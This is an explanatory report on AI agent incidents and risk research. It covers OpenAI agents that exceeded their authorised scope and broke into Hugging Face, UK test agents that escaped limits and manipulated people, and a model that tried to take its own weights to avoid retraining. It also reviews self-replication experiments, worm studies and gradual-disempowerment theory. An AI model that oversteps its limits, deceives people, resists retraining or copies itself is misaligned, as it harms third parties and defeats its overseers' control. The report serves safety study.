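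The announcement did not put GPT-6.1 Astra back on the release schedule. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can consider a model safe enough to train in isolation but not to give to customers.

### Similar incidents

In the incident involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI's models gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and acknowledged that the company had responded badly. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face breach was the most serious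 known case.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had a similar problem. Moody recounts that agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test, invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. The institute has also measured how often agents exceed their instructions in simulations. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off, so the results don't describe the public product, but they suggest that more capable models won't necessarily keep to their limits better.

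### A failure of oversight or a corrected error

The case for calling the breach a failure is strong, because OpenAI did not manage the first step of oversight, which is knowing what the agents are doing. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, but the information did not reach those who could have stopped the tests. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The agents then spent six more days attacking OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face blocked them.

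Some critics think there is a more basic cause than missing monitors. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and need a different culture, not only new rules. Anthropic has also been criticized for how it explained such incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi includes one objection from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress misconfigured tests explained its own models' break-ins better than misaligned goals did. Calvin notes that Anthropic later walked back this claim.

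Better evidence for the other reading comes from September. OpenAI began its pause on 20 September, the same day the research model reached the internet. In July, OpenAI began stopping its tests eight days after the break-in. The second incident was much smaller, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that OpenAI had become much faster at noticing and stopping its agents. The company also let outside researchers read its agents' reasoning and published an account that reflects badly on itself.

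However, the corrections are incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better-behaved models and how much from stronger barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes using both, with isolated environments during research and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally. The barriers may need constant repair if the next model is better at finding flaws.

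The breach fits METR's spring assessment fairly well. The agents overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, and once OpenAI investigated its own agents, it connected them to the breach within a day. They did not resist a determined shutdown. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this was not strictly a rogue deployment from the start, but their activity soon went far beyond anything it had authorised. The outage in early July is harder to reconcile with METR's confidence, because OpenAI was then investigating the service the agents were misusing and still did not realise what they were doing. Investigators may need to know what kind of problem they are looking for in order to detect such activity.

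### What the forecasts would have predicted

*AI as Normal Technology* suggests that accidents will happen where companies leave out known controls, and that repairs will follow. The July tests ran without monitors that OpenAI already used elsewhere, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend isolation and limited permissions, among other remedies. But they also expect market forces to encourage good control, and those forces are weaker for an internal test than for a product. In July, no customer was waiting for the agents' work, and much of the damage fell on another company.

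*AI 2027* anticipated that training could reward models for succeeding through deception and that a company might struggle to tell what its agents were doing. OpenAI's finding about rewarded cheating matches the first point. However, the July agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident plan to control OpenAI or its next model. They also reasoned in text that people could mostly read, unlike Agent-3 in the scenario. In the scenario's race ending, the company keeps going despite warnings. OpenAI did pause training, but its two main pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the doubling time for METR's horizon if that time is four months.

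Under a forecast of agents copying themselves, agents would use stolen access to keep running after the company shuts them down. The July agents gained access to outside computers, but nothing in OpenAI's summary suggests that they copied their own model there.

Gradual disempowerment concerns authority that people hand over willingly, so a break-in is weak evidence for or against it. The investigation afterwards is more relevant, because METR and Redwood had more material than people could read and had to let AI agents do much of the analysis.

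## Rogue replication: agents that copy and fund themselves

In November 2024, METR described rogue replication as a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm could occur. The agents that broke into Hugging Face match only part of that account. As far as anyone has reported, they didn't copy their own model, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping its tests.

### The chain of conditions

In METR's model, agents have to get outside human control, earn or take money, obtain computing power, run more copies and survive attempts to stop them. A lasting failure at any of these steps keeps the agent population small or ends it.

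The first step depends on who holds the model's weights. An agent that reaches its model through a company's interface can copy its own instructions and notes, but the company can still close the agent's accounts. An agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need the company. Hackers could steal the weights, the agent could take them itself, or the developer could publish them for anyone to download.

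Cryptocurrency could make the second step easier. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an agent able to acquire cryptocurrency can acquire almost any resource, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. An agent could also take computing power directly, without needing money. Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on The Guardian, reports that ROME, an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba, broke out of its system and mined cryptocurrency on outside servers. Mining in this way turns taken computing power into money, but an agent can do it without copying itself.

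Sustaining the whole process for months is harder than completing any one step. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR for an estimate that replication requires agents that can complete weeks-long tasks. The longest time horizon METR had published by mid-2026 was at least 16 hours, or about two working days.

METR has since given replication lower priority. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on the risk of losing control of AI across the industry, AI capabilities (including automated AI research), and monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar changes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it from that list. OpenAI moved it to a research category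 that no longer affects whether a model can be released.

One argument for this ordering is that an agent needs to support itself only if nobody else supports it. Agents inside an AI company already have computers and accounts, and a criminal group or a government could provide the same to agents it launched. Serious harm could therefore come well before any agent can fund itself. In the July breach, for example, the agents did their damage using computing power that OpenAI had given them. The argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because no company can withdraw them once they are public.

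### When the population grows

An invented example shows how money limits growth. Suppose each instance, meaning one running copy of an agent, earns $1,500 a month and costs $1,000 a month to run, and a new instance costs $5,000 to set up. Ten instances together save $5,000 a month, enough for one more, so the population can grow by 10% a month if nobody interferes. In general,

monthly growth = (income − running cost) / cost of a new instance − share shut down

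| Share shut down each month | Net monthly growth | 1,000 instances become, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9,850 |
| 5% | 5% | 3,225 |
| 10% | 0% | 1,000 |
| 15% | −5% | 292 |

At a shutdown rate of 10% a month, an instance survives for ten months on average, just long enough to save for one replacement. The population would decline if defenders removed copies faster than the survivors could replace them, even if they missed some. Defenders could also make the business less profitable. If banks and customers learned to refuse these agents and monthly income fell to $1,200, growth before losses would drop from 10% to 4% a month.

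The running cost in the example is realistic. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single A100, a processor that can run the smaller models they tested, at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. There is much less evidence about what an unsupervised agent could earn. Income per copy would probably fall as the number of copies grew, since they would compete for the same freelance jobs or fraud victims.

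At 10% growth a month, one instance would take about ten years to become 100,000. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent writer's variant of the AI Futures Project scenario, about 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. If "early 2027" means February, the population more than doubles every month. To sustain that growth with no shutdowns and the other figures in the example unchanged, each instance would have to earn about $6,750 a month or get its computers without paying for them.

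The scenario's dates now look too early. In October 2026 Anthropic said that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The scenario's definition is looser and includes agents that send money to the people who launched them, but 100,000 such agents would have been hard to miss.

### What researchers have tested

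RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on other computers and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. This standard is generous, because an agent that succeeds in 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The tasks were separate, so the agent never had to complete the whole sequence.

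The UK's AI Security Institute found that success on its replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Air and colleagues note that the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. The institute's figures can't be compared directly with later ones because each group of researchers set different tasks.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether an agent could find a flaw in a website, use it to gain control of the server, and install a working language model there. News reports said that success had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. Those figures are correct, but they describe two generations of Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, installing a different model. Claude's weights are not public, so the agents copied Qwen3.5, a downloadable model from Alibaba. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), excluding four in which it refused.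 Counting the refusals as failures lowers the rate to 73%.

The downloadable models did copy themselves, but at lower rates. A large version of Qwen3.5 succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%. Given one instruction in a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next server without human help.

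In the main experiments with Qwen3.5, success fell to 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. A low success rate therefore slows population growth but stops it only if someone intervenes before the copies have made enough attempts.

The targets were easy. Each had one planted flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection, and each stored its login details where real websites rarely keep them. The instructions also named the server to attack, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could find vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

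A study led by the University of Toronto came closer to testing an agent's ability to choose among targets. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. A downloadable model from 2025, small enough for a single processor, decided how to attack each machine. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and reached as many as seven generations. (Guan and colleagues also write that it broke into 73.8% of the network, but their average of 23.1 machines is 70% of 33. The higher figure is the share of the 31.3 flaws it had correctly identified.)

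Only 44% of attempts gained full control of a machine, but the worm did better than that overall because its copies kept trying. The researchers had planted known types of flaw on every machine. They had also written tools to handle the copying, after finding that the model made too many mistakes when it did this alone. In the main runs they supplied a shared pool of processors for the model's reasoning, so these runs didn't test whether a copy could set up its own model. In a separate test of that step, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded. The worm had no instructions or tools for hiding, so the study provides little evidence about how long it would survive on a monitored network.

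The most recent study used much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), from Anthropic, suggests that small models may be months away from spreading across household devices. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes.

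Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices without password protection. The model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is far too large for such devices, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out. The model ran on an outside server and installed a much smaller model on each device, so the experiment didn't show a model copying itself. Models small enough for the devices couldn't complete the process. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

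| Test | Money | Breaking in | Copying a model | Copies that make copies | Avoiding removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Separate tasks | No | Separate tasks | No | Separate tasks |
| Air and colleagues | No | One planted flaw | Yes | Yes, three in a row | No |
| Guan and colleagues | No | Planted flaws | Yes, with special tools | Yes, up to seven generations | No attempt to hide |
| Zhou and Freeman | No | No password needed | A smaller model | Only with an outside server | No |

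The biggest gap in these tests is that none required an agent to pay for its own computers month after month. RepliBench's tasks on obtaining resources come closest.

They also measured whether agents can replicate when told to, which doesn't establish that they would choose to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. Without that training the rate was 0.5%, so the behaviour depended largely on what the documents told the model.

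### Whether anyone could stop it

A population of agents that hold their own weights has no central off switch. Defenders would have to find each copy, which might be in different countries with different laws. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes their agents needed for each copy with the ten days that organisations typically take to detect an intrusion.

Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from its test results. In the simulation, one instance of Opus became 13,000 in twelve hours, with the population doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the test, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

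Copying a large model is also hard to hide. Qwen3.5's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending that much data through a company's network would be very conspicuous. He expects even moderate monitoring to make the results much less alarming. However, AI companies and research groups move files of this size every day, and they are the most likely to have the processors an agent needs.

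Household devices have weaker monitoring, and past botnets (networks of hijacked devices) give some idea of how quickly people can remove infections from them. Zhou and Freeman cite data on Mirai, a botnet that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when customers received no notice.

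If devices recover at a steady rate, these figures mean that the number of infections halves about every four days with quarantine and every seven days without it. A replicator that would double every five days if left alone would therefore shrink under quarantine and grow without it. One that doubled every three days would grow in both cases. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of "days", so the outcome could depend on how well internet providers respond. The calculation leaves out reinfection, which would help the replicator, and the limited number of vulnerable devices, which would eventually stop its growth.

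An AI replicator might also improve as it spreads. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian report on the study, describes a test in which new copies received records of what earlier copies had done. Their success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Defenders who captured a device could study the same records.

### Copies that people start or tolerate

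Researchers launched the agents in all of these tests and told them what to do. Criminals and governments could do the same and supply the model, the first computers and some money, which would remove much of the difficulty in METR's chain. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, people start most of the copying after a developer publishes a capable enough model. About 70% of the rogue agents try to make money, mostly for the people who launched them, 20% conduct cyberwarfare with state-provided resources, and only 3% have destructive goals.

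Michael Bailey, who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, thinks AI will mainly take over work that people already do to build botnets. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each one, and AI could automate that step. He told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic hadn't convincingly demonstrated this. In his view, AI worms would make familiar attacks less work to carry out, which is a serious problem but doesn't require any agent to act on its own initiative.

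Some people may also let agents spread without intending harm. An open-source personal agent is a program that a user installs on their own computer, connects to their email and other accounts, and leaves running. It usually uses a model hosted by an AI company, so a copy can consist of a few files of instructions and notes, which are much easier to move than 119 gigabytes of weights. The company can cut off all such copies once it recognises them, but any that can switch to another provider or to a downloadable model could keep running.

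Qubit reports that in February 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network initially meant only for AI agents, founded religions and began making plans against human control. This is weak evidence of rogue replication because people had set up the agents and may have encouraged their posts, and an agent can write about escaping without being able to do it.

Employees who run agents without their company's approval present a more ordinary version of the problem. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November paper, argue that such agents could multiply the unapproved software in a firm, because they create scripts and automated processes, some of which are agents themselves. In their model, the number of unapproved tools X changes each month as follows:

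X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + tools that employees' agents create

Here δ is the share of tools that the firm removes or employees abandon each month, φ is the share of tools that are agents, and σ is the number of new tools each agent creates per month without being asked. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents. This is the same condition as in the example of self-funding agents, except that the employer unknowingly pays for the tools.

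For example, if a fifth of the tools are agents and each creates one new tool every two months, σφ is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10% a month. A firm that retires 5% of its tools a month is above the threshold, and its stock eventually grows by at least 5% a month. If it retires 15%, and employees' agents add half a tool per employee each month, the stock levels off at ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis use figures like these only to illustrate the model. They acknowledge that real growth would run into limits the model omits, such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks.

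A firm can't deliberately remove tools it doesn't know about. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that companies see roughly a third of the AI their staff use. If that applied to these tools and employees abandoned none of them, the firm would have to retire 30% of the tools it could see each month to offset monthly growth of 10%. They also cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61% had avoided revealing their use.

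These surveys show that people bring in AI and hide it, but not that the resulting tools reproduce. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. Many firms would also find the number easier to reduce than the model suggests, because they own the laptops and pay for the accounts the agents run on.

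## Gradual disempowerment: loss of human influence without a takeover

In gradual disempowerment, people voluntarily hand over work and decisions to AI systems, often for good reasons, until they have little influence over the economy, culture or the state. Rogue agents, by contrast, would take computers and money that nobody had given them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of influence could become permanent without a sudden takeover, even if no AI system tries to gain power. This is a prediction about incentives, not a finding from data. The version at ICML, a machine learning conference, was a position paper (*Position*), a format for defending a view.

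People have always delegated decisions to doctors, managers and civil servants, so delegation alone is not disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to get it back. A shareholder who ignores the company but could still vote to dismiss its board does not meet the second condition. The paper represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but notes that any such assessment depends on which kinds of influence matter. The number also doesn't show who has the influence, so a society ruled by ten people could score as high as a democracy.

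### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions directly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add that people also have indirect influence because institutions need them. Companies need employees and customers, armies need soldiers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. Because people can withhold their labour or cooperation, even owners and rulers who care little about them have reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, even if no laws change.

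Workers influence the economy because they can strike or move to a competitor, and because their spending gives companies a reason to make what they want. As agents replace workers, income shifts to the owners of companies, land and computers. If firms also let agents choose products, suppliers and investments, people lose influence as managers too. Output could keep rising while a growing share of it consists of chips, power stations and services that automated companies sell to one another.

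Culture has also depended on people to produce it. A belief that left a community unable to feed itself tended to disappear along with the community. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticises most of the thesis but agrees that this limit would no longer apply once AI did the productive work. AI systems could then write most of the news, stories and arguments that people encounter, and favour whatever holds their attention.

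A state that relies on income tax and human soldiers has to bargain with its citizens. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a document or resign. A government that taxed a few AI companies and automated its police and offices would have less need to bargain. Elections might continue, but politicians would have fewer practical reasons to respect the results.

People normally use their influence in one of these areas to correct problems in another. For example, workers who lose their jobs to agents can vote for a tax on the companies that own them. Such a tax is harder to pass if those companies' AI systems produce most political news, and if the government depends on the companies for revenue and administration. Consumers could boycott the companies, but people without wages have little spending to withdraw. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect losses of influence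 in the three areas to reinforce one another.

The same links can also protect people. Voters with savings and reliable news could use the state to defend both. The thesis holds only if people lose influence faster than they can correct the loss, and Kulveit and colleagues think competition could cause this.

### How obedient agents could produce this result

Suppose 100 firms each consider replacing their staff with agents that do exactly what the firm asks. Replacement saves a firm $10 million a year, but its former employees buy less, which costs each of the 100 firms $0.2 million in profit. A firm that acts alone gains $9.8 million. If all 100 act, each saves $10 million but loses $20 million, a net loss of $10 million. A firm that held out while the other 99 acted would lose $19.8 million and save nothing.

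The harm in this example comes from the firms' separate decisions. Their agents all obey them and hide nothing, so better obedience would not prevent the harm. The firms could avoid it by agreeing on a limit or by accepting a law that imposed one, but their agents may also be lobbying against such a law on the firms' instructions.

An agent may also serve an institution rather than anyone in it. A benefits office that must close cases quickly could use an agent that does so but leaves closed some that a human clerk would have reopened out of sympathy. The director may dislike the result but could be dismissed for missing the target. Institutions already pursue targets that few of their members would choose, and staff soften the effects by using their own judgement. Agents that followed the targets more closely would remove some of that protection.

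### RAND's model of human agency

The thesis is hard to test without a definition of influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They look at decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

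A five-member committee under majority rule illustrates the idea. Any three members can decide, and there are ten ways to choose three from five. If a of the five members are AI systems, the number of all-human groups of three is

(5 − a)(4 − a)(3 − a) / 6

| AI members | Three people | Two people, one AI | One person, two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
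| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The first replacement changes a fifth of the seats but removes six of the ten all-human groups. With two AI members, people still hold a majority, but they can decide without an AI vote only if all three agree. After the third replacement, people need an AI vote to decide anything, and the AI members can decide everything on their own.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can erode human agency. Human disenfranchisement reduces the number of people who decide. If two of the committee's five members leave and nobody replaces them, two votes are enough to win. If only one member remains, that person decides alone. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power. If the committee keeps its five people and adds two AI members, a majority needs four votes, and only five of the 35 possible groups of four are all human. Replacing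 a person with an AI system, as in the table, combines both.

The third way, agenda control, limits the options people vote on without changing the voting itself. Suppose the committee has to choose among 20 bids for a contract and an AI system first reduces them to three. All five members are people and all ten groups are intact, but the members can't choose a bid they never see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know which options the AI had excluded.

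To track these changes, Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The committee example shows why one measure is not enough. As AI members replace people, there are always ten minimal coalitions of three, and only their membership changes. In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one AI system or one person, so the end state alone does not distinguish rule by AI from human dictatorship.

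Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be slow and expensive. These are separate assumptions that don't follow from counting coalitions. For example, a committee with three AI members could still be easy to reform if an elected parliament can abolish it.

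The model also has to treat each AI member as a participant with its own vote. If an AI votes exactly as an absent member has instructed, counting the AI in that member's place overstates the loss of human influence. The count may also leave out a shared influence when three people each send an AI that runs on the same company's model.

### Ownership, votes and loyal AI

Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages but not that they would lose economic power. Machines don't automatically own what they produce, so if agents earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI could invest it for them. If agents did earn wages, competition from newly made copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. People would then keep most of the money, so most of the demand for culture would still come from them.

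How well this works depends on whether human-owned wealth grows as fast as AI-controlled wealth. Suppose people control 90% of all capital and it grows by 3% a year, while AI systems control the other 10%. If the AI-controlled capital grows by 5% a year, people's share falls to 50% after 114 years. If it grows by 13% a year, that takes only 24 years. Davidson would reply that the gap in growth rates need not exist, because owners can let their own AI invest without supervision. This would protect their wealth, but they would be delegating every decision about it to the AI.

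Defenders of the thesis add that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments or benefits can't. Income can also belong to a person in name only. Britain's tax authority collects revenue on behalf of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

The king is an awkward example for the defenders, however, because English monarchs did not lose power quietly through delegation. Parliament's forces defeated and executed Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne in another revolt. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those who resisted. This history is evidence that rulers can keep formal authority after losing real power, but also that people notice the loss and fight over it.

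Whether voting would protect people is similarly disputed. Citizens without jobs could still elect a government that taxed AI and paid them an income, but this would protect them only if officials carried out the result and voters understood what was happening. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. He also expects people to notice when others suffer from manipulative content, and to imitate those who avoid it. His critics answer that culture shapes what people want, so consumer demand isn't an independent check on the companies that shape it.

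Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the largest states and AI companies could lose power if their AI is aligned, meaning it does what they intend. There are few of them, a truthful AI could warn them, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. In a post he labels very rough, he guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

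Control could become concentrated through similar steps. A podcast published by Qureshi describes companies replacing employees with AI systems that are intensely loyal to a small group at the top. Such systems might follow improper orders that employees could refuse. Most people would lose influence whether or not a few people keep control, but the remedy differs. If a few people do keep control, limiting what loyal AI systems will do for them matters more than making those systems more obedient.

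Davidson also constructs a version of the thesis that he finds more plausible than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and their systems don't seek power but aren't fully truthful. People who delegate more to AI gain an advantage over their neighbours, adopt beliefs that justify delegating, and prefer AI that plays down the long-term downsides. Those who want honest advice can still buy it, but they become a shrinking minority. He doubts that this partial alignment would last, because companies would also use millions of AI systems to improve alignment.

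### When delegation increases a person's power

A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may gain influence by having an AI system read a lease and draft a complaint. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways, since he can now build apps and simulations he couldn't before. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

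This objection refutes any claim that delegation is harmful in itself. It still matters whether the person can recognise a bad result and take the task back. A passenger doesn't control the aircraft but chooses the destination and can choose another airline next time. If every airline used the same booking agent and that agent stopped offering some destinations, the passenger would lose influence despite never having controlled the aircraft.

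People may become less able to take a task back from an AI system as they keep using it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an adviser that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose an official independently checks 80% of an AI system's recommendations at first, and good results lead her to check 5% fewer each month. After two years she checks about 23%, although the system's formal authority has not changed. Testing individual answers before deployment would miss this danger, because it grows with repeated use.

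Davidson would postpone much of the work on gradual disempowerment because he thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better evidence and help from AI. Waiting would be risky if there were a point beyond which people could no longer recover. A theoretical model described by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative includes such a point. In the model, agents give people accurate answers for their own circumstances, so people learn less for themselves and contribute less to shared knowledge. Moderately accurate AI can make society better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. Nobody has found such a threshold in the real world.

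### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies change. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people would dispute what AI means, organise against it and form political alliances, and that countries would adopt it at different speeds. He expects such conflict to redirect, reverse or interrupt the process.

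Jedlička also argues that expectations can cause disruption before the technology does. A bank can fail because customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expect agents to replace them might strike or elect a government that bans certain uses, even if the agents would not have been good enough to replace them. He calls this kind of disruption a social singularity. It could protect human influence, but it could also bring violence or emergency rule.

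His criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it doesn't establish that resistance would succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Under the thesis, institutions come to depend less on people, so resistance might fail later on. It should be most effective while institutions still depend on people, which is also when the loss of influence is hardest to see.

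### What researchers have measured

The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals who rely on a chatbot's judgement instead of their own. It used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send Claude's scripts word for word.

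Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these two figures lower bounds, because someone who later regrets following advice may never return to mention it.

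Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect a change in who gives ratings, so it isn't firm evidence of a trend across all use. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. Companies that train models on such ratings may reward deference that users later regret.

The classifications are approximate. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% fell within one level on a four-level scale, but that counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers distinguish the individual problem they measured from the permanent, structural loss of influence that paper describes. The study provides little evidence about agents that act alone, or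 about who controls a company or a ministry.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures closer to their thesis, including how much AI systems spend without supervision and their share of major corporate decisions. The available spending figures are much cruder. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, reported that its AI payment service had handled more than 120 million transactions in one week by mid-2026. People can use the service to order food and drinks through Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, so many of those payments may be for purchases people chose themselves.

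Payment records could make this distinction clearer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates to link a purchase to what the user authorised. Researchers could in principle use these records to separate purchases that a person approved individually from those an agent chose within a general limit. Authority to sign contracts needs a further distinction, because an agent that renews a software licence on fixed terms decides much less than one that selects the supplier and negotiates the price.

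There is even less evidence on government. Sharma and colleagues mention that British MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches, which may affect how politicians argue but doesn't give AI the power to decide. It would be more informative to know how often officials follow an AI recommendation on a benefit claim, a tax inspection or a public contract, and whether they had time to reach a different conclusion. Moon and Boudreaux want governments to track, over several years, who belongs to decisive coalitions, and say there are not yet any widely accepted measures of eroding agency.

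### Why adoption does not measure disempowerment

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with related news. A planned Gradual Disempowerment Index is meant to measure how much agency people are losing. Both projects are difficult because the easiest numbers to collect, such as the share of firms using AI or the share of text it writes, don't show whether people or AI systems are making the decisions.

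How much influence people lose to AI depends on more than how much of the work it does. Two benefits offices might each use agents for 90% of their cases. In the first, elected officials set the rules, claimants can appeal to a trained person, and staff regularly handle cases themselves. In the second, agents also draft the rules and hear the appeals, and nobody remembers how to process a claim. Only the second office has lost much of its ability to change course. A third office might use AI only to choose which policy options reach the minister, which would give the AI considerable influence at an adoption rate close to zero.

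People can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer find their way by the stars. That person can still go where they want. But a judge who could no longer assess evidence would lose influence, because that skill is part of making the decision.

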